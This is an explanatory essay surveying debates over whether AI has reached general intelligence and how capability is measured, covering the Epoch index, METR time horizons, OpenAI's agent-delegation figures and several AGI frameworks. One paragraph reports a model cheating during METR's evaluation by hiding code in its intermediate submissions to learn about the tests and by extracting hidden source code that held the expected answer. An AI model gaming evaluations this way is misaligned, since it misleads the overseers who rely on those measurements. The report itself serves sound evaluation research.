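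As in the probability example, the same exam result is stronger evidence about a person than about a model, because a person without general abilities would hardly ever achieve it. Maudlin goes further. When another reader asked whether any performance could convince him, he said that output alone could not, citing a look-up table like Block's. That seems too strict, because he describes the judgement as an inference to the best explanation, and a model that kept succeeding at unfamiliar tasks would make the other explanations less and less plausible.

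Daniel Story, another commenter, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the requirement of a body as biased towards humans. An alien communicating by radio might well be intelligent and still fall short of doing almost everything a human mind does, since that arguably includes controlling a body. Chen and colleagues could reply that movement is not a cognitive task, but then their conclusion depends on which tasks they count as cognitive. *Turing cycles* (2026) raises a related complaint, that they move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

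The answer about the chess master is less convincing than the others because it assumes that intelligence means having skills. It shows that slow learners can become just as good at chess. But Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn new things efficiently, and by that definition the player who needed only one year is probably more intelligent.

Their best evidence is on the first line of the table. A model can't have memorised the answer to an unpublished problem, and if training in one subject improves its work in another, its developers have not had to train each skill separately. Experiments are needed to show how far this goes, and results on exams that developers could prepare for add little evidence.

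Steven Pinker, writing about earlier models such as GPT-3, doubted that the question was worth asking. He thought people talked about AGI because the models amazed them, without analysing what AGI would be. He also asked why anyone should care whether the best driving system would make a good babysitter. An engineer might not care, but someone who wants to know what other jobs the system can do has reason to.

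### The reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short response in *Nature* and a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and colleagues confuse success at tasks with intelligence. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people have since weakened the term to fit benchmark scores.

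They argue first that benchmarks are easy to game. Eugene Goostman, an early chatbot, reportedly passed a version of Turing's test by exploiting superficial conversational cues and gullible judges. They also cite medical studies in which models still answered correctly after researchers removed key information, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions. These studies are good evidence against trusting medical benchmarks, and they resemble the finding that models solved SNLI items without reading the first sentence. But such shortcuts do not explain how a model could solve a new mathematics problem.

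Critics also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had not seen the photographs before. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

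The news study shows how much a comparison of final answers can miss. But the researchers found the difference by looking at another kind of behaviour, how confidence changed with the evidence. Their result therefore supports wider and better tests more strongly than it supports the claim that behaviour can't settle whether a system has general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the original standard, although that definition depends entirely on behaviour.

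Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite two studies from 2023 on how few workplace tasks AI could do reliably, an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms were seeing meaningful returns. The two studies are older than the models under discussion, and the productivity figure is a forecast. Firms may also be slow to use a capable system because of its cost, the law or their own habits. Chen and colleagues reject profitability as a standard for intelligence. But if a system used for ordinary work kept failing at tasks that an average employee can do, that would count against its meeting even their definition.

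Neither side has established its main claim. The critics are right that high scores on known tests are not enough, but to support the claim in their title, that statistical approximation is different from general intelligence, they need to explain what the approximation can't do. Chen and colleagues have shown that several common requirements for general intelligence are unfair to machines, but not that current models can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, which would take a systematic survey of those tasks.

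### A proof and a driving lesson

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's AI model, Claude, to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to NDTV (2026), Elon Musk said the proof showed that superintelligence had arrived, and welcomed the world to the "Singularity". Yann LeCun replied on 22 November that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that still could not manage level-5 driving, which means driving without human help wherever and whenever a person could. He said that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training.

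The proof has stood up well so far. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Lean doesn't check whether the statement being proved is really the Riemann Hypothesis, so people had to check that as well. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

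Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof in the ordinary way. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge published no human-readable version because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so the listing does not mean anyone has found a mistake.

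Even if the proof is correct, Musk's conclusion does not follow. Superintelligence usually means being far better than people at almost everything, and this was one result in one subject, produced by a person and a model together. Alpöge chose the approach, building on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says near the end it "far outpaced me". IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not say which version of Claude he used, so nobody can check how the same model performs on other tasks.

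The proof is much better evidence against the claim that language models only repeat what they have read, because there was no known proof to repeat. Chollet's argument may still partly apply, though. Because Lean can check any attempted proof automatically, developers can give a model almost unlimited practice at formal mathematics, much as they can with a video game. A model could become extraordinarily good at mathematics this way without improving as much at work that no program can check.

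LeCun's argument has gaps too. One user replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training before the first driving lesson. Those years taught the teenager how objects move and what pedestrians are likely to do, so the 20 hours are only the last part of the learning. *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* also lists learning to drive, along with finding the key trick in a hard mathematical problem, as an example of how little practice people need, but it raises the question of whether these are the same skill. Another user said that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying passengers. Even if that is true, the taxi service covers only certain areas, so it is not level 5.

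The systems that drive cars are also different from the system that worked on the proof. A self-driving car has to react within a fraction of a second, using cameras and other sensors, and a mistake can kill someone. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about what Claude can do, for much the same reason Firestone gives against comparing people and machines under different conditions. LeCun's example counts against Musk's claim, because a superintelligence in the usual sense should be able to drive or build something that can. It counts less against the claim by Chen and colleagues, who do not require physical skills for general intelligence.

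In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described the same contrast as LeCun. He observed that computers could more easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless although they are very complicated. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because people are not especially good at it.

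If Moravec is right, how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

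## Putting many tasks on one scale, and checking it against real work

To combine many tasks in one number, researchers need to know how hard each task is for a machine. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks from AI models' scores on them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the time a skilled person needs for each task. METR's result is in hours, so researchers can compare it with what happens when people give real work to AI agents, which are models that carry out a task step by step with tools such as a code editor.

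### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A plain average of benchmark scores stops working after a few years. Researchers drop the old tests once models saturate them, and the old models would score close to zero on the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this with an *item-response model*, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that

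expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

An AI model whose capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D, should score 50%. The expected score approaches 100% as C rises above D and zero as C falls below it, and the slope, a, determines how quickly the score changes. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

In the following invented example, the old model and the new one have no test in common, but a third model took both tests.

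| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not taken |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not taken | 50% |

Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1 and the easy test's difficulty is set at 100. The old model scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability is also 100. The middle model scored 88% on it, which requires a capability 20 points above the difficulty, or 120. The middle model scored 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 20 points above the model's capability, or 140. The new model scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 140, which is 40 points higher than the old model's.

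The chain also passes on errors. If the middle model had seen some answers to the easy test and scored 95% instead of 88%, its estimated capability would be about 129. The hard test and the new model would then both move up to about 149, so the new model would gain nine points because of another model's contamination. The real index has many benchmarks and many models connecting them, so one bad score distorts the results much less, but contamination that affects most old benchmarks would not cancel out.

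Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In September 2026 Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and that OpenAI's own similar index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. OpenAI's index includes tests the company wrote, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show that OpenAI is progressing faster than the field.

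### What an index point means

None of these numbers marks human level or AGI. If Epoch added 100 to every capability and difficulty, the formula would predict the same scores, because only the difference between C and D matters. The predictions would also stay the same if Epoch doubled every capability and difficulty and halved the slopes. Epoch therefore had to choose the zero and the size of a point, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and did so by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

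Researchers could put people on the scale by giving them the same benchmarks, but a single number would describe them badly. The formula assumes that the benchmarks have the same order of difficulty for every person and model. The six-year-olds who beat AI models at simple visual tasks would fail graduate physics questions, while many models show nearly the opposite pattern. A person's place on the index would therefore depend heavily on how many tests of each kind Epoch had included.

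Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more basic objection. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a big leap, require an *interval scale*, on which a step of one unit always means the same amount of improvement. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability has this property. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but a small gain in score might reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. For example, Lewis notes that any success rate above zero at something like making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative, and improving the rate afterwards would matter much less.

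Lewis's objection also applies to the ECI. Its formula spaces the models out along a line, but the spacing depends partly on the choice of formula. If we replaced every capability C with 2 to the power of C/10 and changed the curve to match, the new formula would predict exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, but the steady rise of 14 points a year would become exponential. The objection doesn't affect the ranking of the models, but it is a strong reason not to read much into whether the line on the chart is straight or bends upwards.

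### METR's time horizon

METR measures task length by the time human experts need, a unit that people already understand. As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long experts take to complete each task, then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which its chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and reported that the time human experts took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. Human time is therefore a good guide to difficulty for machines within METR's set of software and reasoning tasks, though Moravec's paradox implies that it is a poor guide for skills such as walking and seeing.

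If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's 50% horizon, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

This is Epoch's formula with log₂ h as the capability and log₂ t as the difficulty. Because of the logarithm, doubling a task's length makes the same difference whether it goes from one hour to two or from ten to twenty. The slope b sets the size of that difference.

Take a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.6. On a task that takes a person 20 hours, which is one doubling more, its chance of success is about 35%. To find its 80% horizon, note that a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 2 to the power of 2.31 is about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or two hours. Stricter requirements shorten it quickly:

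| Required chance of success | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 95% | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

The gap was even larger for a real model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first measured its 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Those two figures imply a slope of about 0.4. The model was much better than older ones at long tasks but no more reliable on short ones.

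Gary Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the chart doesn't cover 95% or 99% success, or anything except software. He is right that few employers would keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. But METR can't simply publish a 99% horizon, because one faulty task in a hundred would be enough to put 99% out of reach for a perfect model. A 99% horizon calculated from the formula would also mostly reflect the assumed shape of the curve.

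The ten hours in a ten-hour horizon refer to how long a person takes on the tasks, not how long the model can work alone. The model may finish or fail in minutes. Because METR chose the tasks, the horizon also does not mean that the model will succeed at half of whatever a person does in a ten-hour day.

### How firm the horizons are

METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of 228 tasks, in January. The first four rows of the table come from that revision. The last row is METR's estimate, as reported by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

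| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

(METR corrected an error in its modelling in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.)

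The intervals widen because METR ran out of hard tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, researchers need tasks it usually fails as well as tasks it usually solves, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones they had. David Rein of METR warned readers: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new suite nearly saturated within weeks of its release. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

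The choice of tasks affected the results too. When METR changed the suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new suite better but says the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so a slightly different trend.

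METR treated the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in those times. It found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since the successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that some experts fail. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. The rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for long tasks would then understate their difficulty. ErnestScribbler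 did not have the data to check this.

Models also sometimes score by breaking the rules. METR (2026) reported in June that when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how it treated attempts at cheating. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes would credit the model with the skill needed to solve the problem. But counting them all as failures could understate its ability, because it might also have been able to do the task without cheating.

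### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time for horizons at 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time that METR had found for 2019 to 2025.

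The growth is clearest on tasks that a program can mark, but METR also included tasks that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to rate philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. This task is probably the collection of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5. Those tests also included a cut-down version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Researchers can score most of that contest by timing it, but the quality of an argument is a matter of opinion, so they can only check a model's rating against people's ratings.

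In the other task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that METR rates designs by Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar", whereas models' designs a year ago were "clearly below the bar". These statements are consistent if the bar is a minimum standard for a competent proposal and "useful" means that a researcher would actually run the evaluation. They conflict if clearing the bar means being useful, and a second-hand summary isn't enough to establish which reading is right. On either reading, the models did much worse on this task than on long programming tasks.

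Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short.

### Why tests favour tasks that a program can mark

Part of the reason is the time it takes experts to mark answers. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and its makers want six attempts at each from 20 models. That is 24,000 answers. If an expert needs half an hour to mark each one, the marking takes 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. A program can do it overnight and will give the same answer the same mark every time. Two experts may mark the same answer differently, which adds noise and makes it harder to tell similar models apart.

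This preference shapes the tasks themselves. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differed from real ones. Automatic scoring restricted the form a solution could take, which made the tasks less open-ended and left less room for value judgements. The tasks also involved no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few required careful use of a limited resource, and few punished a single mistake. Lee adds that people at work often have to find out what needs doing, that the goal may change halfway through, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result was good.

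Developers have a similar reason to prefer such tasks in training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a problem many times and its developers strengthen whatever led to success, so they need a quick and reliable way to recognise success, which mathematics and programming provide. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in those two subjects, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A fourth measure, a test that gave models no outside tools, did not show the acceleration, though Epoch had too little earlier data to be sure.

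Test makers and developers have independently picked the same kind of task, the kind a program can check, so benchmarks sample the area where models have had the most practice. Suppose a program can check 40% of the tasks in some job. Over a year, a model's success rate rises from 40% to 80% on those tasks and from 20% to 30% on the rest. A benchmark made only of checkable tasks will show a gain of 40 points, while success over the whole job will have risen 22 points, from 28% to 50%.

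Witkin goes much further and argues that METR's chart is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group drawn from its own circles. Both criticisms are reasons to distrust the exact number of hours. But companies pay people to repair programs and train small models, and going from four-minute tasks to twelve-hour ones in three years is a change that any employer of programmers would notice. Researchers can measure how much of that change carries over to ordinary assignments.

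### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI began to publish such measurements in September 2026, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, and extended them on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. OpenAI's researchers gave coding agents assignments in the course of their work, and the figures estimate how often the agents completed them without human help.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
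|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is clear progress on real work, but success rates varied widely by type of assignment. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar gives OpenAI's figures for broader categories, which range from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

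Because the researchers were not running an experiment, it is hard to tell how much of the rise to credit to the models. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks people chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Researchers who learn what agents are good at will stop giving them hopeless assignments, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. But if researchers come to trust the agents and hand over harder work, the rate will understate the improvement. The published figures are still more informative than what is available about OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic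 in October 2026* (2026).

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a task that would take a researcher three hours. Delegating the task saves about an hour on average if checking the result takes 20 minutes, but loses a few minutes if checking takes an hour and a half. Checking matters because, according to TechRadar, work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. Even so, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at customer prices, though the company's researchers don't pay for that use themselves.

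### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like these discredit the forecasts based on METR's chart. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* calculates 80% horizons from the companies' own data and gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for failures that occur when a researcher's instructions are ambiguous, the task is impossible or a tool breaks.

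Naam uses a rule of thumb to predict horizons from benchmark scores. Among the models METR has tested, about five extra points on the Epoch index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. For current models, the rule predicts a horizon of roughly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times as long as the one he finds there, and roughly six hours at Google, 41 times as long. He blames the gap on a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks that a program can mark. He says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

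OpenAI agrees with part of this. Newsroom America reports that the company found its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

A defender of the benchmark could argue that the two sets of times are based on different kinds of workers. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while the people at OpenAI and Google are specialists working on systems they know well. Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. A job that counts as ten hours for METR's programmer might then count as one hour at OpenAI, so a model that could just manage it would have a ten-hour horizon on one measure and a one-hour horizon on the other, without being any worse at real work. If the full factor of ten applies, the gap at OpenAI shrinks from 33-fold to about threefold. Naam's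 starting point is also a prediction for models that METR has not measured. The longest 80% horizon he shows on METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI rather than 33, although Mythos is a different company's model.

The 80% level is also very sensitive to faulty assignments. The earlier model with a ten-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 had an 80% horizon of two hours. If 15% of its assignments were impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, it would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. It can do that only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less, so its measured 80% horizon would fall to a fifth even though the model had not changed. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he says that his conclusions hardly change under other assumptions. But the example shows how much the 80% horizon depends on getting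 the adjustment right, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the assignments.

The claim about slow growth seems to fit the 80% horizon better than the 50% horizon. A rough estimate from OpenAI's table treats each group of tasks as having a single middling length and draws METR's curve through the two points for each month. On this estimate, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points per month are very few for drawing a curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. But METR found the same pattern for Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when the 50% horizon jumped and the 80% horizon stayed where it was.

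If that pattern is real, Naam and the forecasters are each describing part of it. Agents would have been improving at long assignments about as fast as a benchmark enthusiast would expect, while the length of task people can hand over without checking has barely grown. Naam's evidence is strong evidence against reading a nine-hour horizon as nine hours of dependable work, but weaker evidence that progress on real tasks is slow. He concedes that exponential growth closes gaps quickly, and that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. At five months per doubling, that would take about three years, provided that the growth continues and also occurs at the 80% level.

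### Tests made of paid work

Research at AI companies consists largely of programming, which models have been trained on most. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 were designed to cover a wider range of paid work, and both used human judges instead of automatic marking.

For GDPval, OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, to write tasks based on their own work. A model received the instructions and any reference files and produced a document, spreadsheet or similar piece of work. Other professionals then compared the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. At launch in September 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in nearly half of comparisons.

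The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month later. It consists of 240 projects that paid freelancers had already completed, in areas such as architecture, game design and video. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would have accepted an AI agent's version of each project. They found the best agent's work acceptable on 2.5% of the projects.

Several generations of models have come out since, so neither figure describes what AI can do now. But the systems tested dated from about the same time, and both tests plausibly represented work that people pay for. The freelance projects were longer, and many required unusual file types, such as three-dimensional models, in which one broken part could spoil the whole. In GDPval, models received a complete brief and produced one piece of work at a time. Someone who wanted to know in 2025 how close AI was to outperforming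 people at "most economically valuable work", the phrase used in OpenAI's charter, could have concluded "about halfway" or "hardly started", depending on which test they consulted.

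## Measuring breadth and the learning of new tasks directly

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure whether AI can do particular kinds of paid work. Other researchers have tried to measure generality itself. Some list the abilities that make up human intelligence and test a system on each. Chollet and his colleagues instead give systems unfamiliar problems and measure how well they learn to solve them.

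### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", a grid that separates how many tasks a system can do from how well it does them. It has two columns. "Narrow" means a single task or a clearly defined set of tasks. "General", as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces it, means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows compare the system with people:

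| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as an example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI". They say that, by Morris and colleagues' account, AI systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI".

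To earn a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most tasks. A model that beat 99% of lawyers and programmers but did worse than the median worker at most other tasks would still be "emerging". But the grid doesn't include a test, so someone has to decide which tasks count and how many of them make up "most". Even summaries of the framework disagree about where it placed the systems of its time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* says it rated them as "Competent" narrow AI and not AGI at any level.

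Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that this grid classifies every system as either narrow or general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. These levels would distinguish a model that can only write code from one that can do most office work, but they require a way to count tasks. Translation, for example, could count as one task or thousands, one for each pair of languages.

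### One score for ten abilities

The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues require of AGI avoid the problem of counting tasks. Psychologists developed the theory behind them, known as Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, by applying factor analysis to more than a century of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the best-supported model of human intelligence and note that nearly all major intelligence tests given one-to-one now draw on it. They give each of ten abilities a maximum of 10 points:

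| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

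The zero scores are the most useful part of the table. Someone who knew only GPT-5's mathematics results might not guess that it scored zero for storing new memories, which includes remembering the gist of a story and continuing to apply a user's earlier correction.

The total score is harder to defend. Aguilera Briones points out that the theory fixes the list of abilities but not how to adapt tests of people to machines, how much each ability should count, or how to combine the results. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to emphasize breadth. As a result, speed, which includes reaction time and how fast the system can move a virtual mouse, counts as much as all of mathematics. A company could therefore raise its model's score by buying faster computers.

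The theory also describes how abilities vary among people, and machines may not follow the same pattern. A person who knows a great deal must have been able to store memories, but GPT-5 scored 9 for knowledge despite scoring 0 for memory storage, because it acquired its knowledge during training.

### Why the choice of average matters

The total is an ordinary average, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Suppose system A scores 100 in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth, while system B scores 90 in all ten. Both average 90. The *geometric mean* is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. It is still 90 for B, but it is 0 for A because one of A's scores is 0.

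The ordinary average makes sense if each ability contributes separately to general intelligence, and the geometric mean makes sense if every ability is indispensable. If A's missing ability is long-term memory, the ordinary average doesn't reflect that A could never learn a new job. But the geometric mean also gives strange results, such as a score of 0 for people with brain injuries who can't form lasting memories but can still reason and hold a conversation.

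The geometric mean would also give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0, hiding the progress between them. If GPT-5 had scored one point for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen from 57 to 58, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to about 49. A measure this sensitive to one test tracks progress poorly, although it may be a reasonable way to check that nothing essential is missing.

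### A profile instead of a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's successor to the Levels of AGI grid, avoids choosing an average. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Shane Legg, also list ten abilities, but theirs include attention, social cognition, and *metacognition* (knowing and managing one's own thinking). They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware, and recommend measuring it separately. They say earlier efforts, including Chollet's and Hendrycks's, did not cover human cognition fully or compare systems with people rigorously enough.

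Their procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on many private tasks for each ability, with an independent party checking both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.
3. Report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each ability.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on any ability would probably struggle with some real tasks, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. Most people would fail the second condition. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten, and even if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, only about one in 11 would be. Chen and colleagues argue that any requirement ordinary people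 fail is too strict, so they would have to reject this condition as a definition of AGI.

The paper illustrates the method with three invented systems because good tests don't yet exist for several of the abilities. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and say they are working with academics to fill them.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

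Chollet thinks that even a complete list of skills would miss the point, because developers can buy skill with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he proposed to measure how efficiently a system turns what it starts with, and what it experiences, into new skill. His formula is long, but for a single task the idea is roughly

efficiency = (skill reached × novelty of the task) / (prior knowledge + experience)

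Intelligence is then the average over a range of tasks. "Novelty" means how far the situations in the test differ from those the system learned from. "Prior knowledge" means the useful information the system had at the start, including anything its programmers built in.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 80 on a task with a novelty of 1, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. The first system needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 190. Efficiency is skill times novelty, divided by the sum of knowledge and experience, so the first system scores 80/20 = 4 and the second scores 80/200 = 0.4. The first is ten times as efficient, but the two would tie on a benchmark that recorded only skill. If programmers had written the solution into a third system, the task's novelty for that system would be zero, and so would its efficiency.

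Nobody can calculate this for a real system because, like Legg and Hutter's measure, it depends on finding the shortest programs that solve a task. Nobody knows how much of a language model's training data is relevant to a new puzzle, either. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), avoids the calculation by trying to hold the denominator steady. The puzzles require only *core knowledge*, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another, and they come with very few examples. If everyone starts with about the same relevant knowledge and sees the same examples, a higher score means more efficient learning. The comparison fails if a system has practised on thousands of similar puzzles.

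### One ARC puzzle

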